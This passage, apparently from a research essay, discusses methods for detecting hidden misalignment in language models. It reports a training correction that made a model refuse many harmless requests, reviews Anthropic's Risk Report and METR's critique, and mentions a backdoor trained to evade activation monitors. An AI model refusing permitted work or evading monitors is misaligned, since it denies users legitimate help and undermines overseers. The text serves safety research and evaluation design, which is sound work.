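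As a side effect, the correction also cut accuracy from 96% to 52% on harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, when the better answer was also the longer or more heavily formatted one. Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace much of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and they confirmed the link with an ablation. These methods helped investigate a known failure, but the researchers noticed it because the benchmark had a category for it.

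### What current practice asks for

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes two claims about absence: that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low. It also acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Misalignment that appears only under a rare trigger is an extreme case.

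METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither.

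A useful result would give the probability that the method would have detected a behaviour of a stated strength and frequency. A statement that an analyst found no suspicious curvature wouldn't answer METR's criticism. Researchers could estimate the detection probability by planting such behaviours in copies of the model and counting how many the method finds. They would also need to report how often the method flags copies without planted behaviours.

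Interpretability teams have meanwhile moved towards tools they can use sooner. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team describes a shift from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their text less useful for monitoring. The team's tools for translating activations into text already contribute to monitors in production, but it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from complete reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

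Curvature methods are further from routine use than activation monitors, but there is a case for developing them. They need only a loss and some text, and work at any checkpoint, whereas a supervised activation probe needs labelled examples of the concept it should detect. They may also catch what activation monitors miss, as curvature did with the backdoor trained to evade those monitors. A developer could presumably train a model to evade a curvature detector too.

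Not needing labels helps least with rare behaviours, because choosing suspect or trusted inputs is itself a kind of labelling. A fair test would give analysts several models, only some with a rare planted behaviour, without telling them the trigger. They could then compare curvature with activation monitors and plain gradient norms at the same false positive rate.
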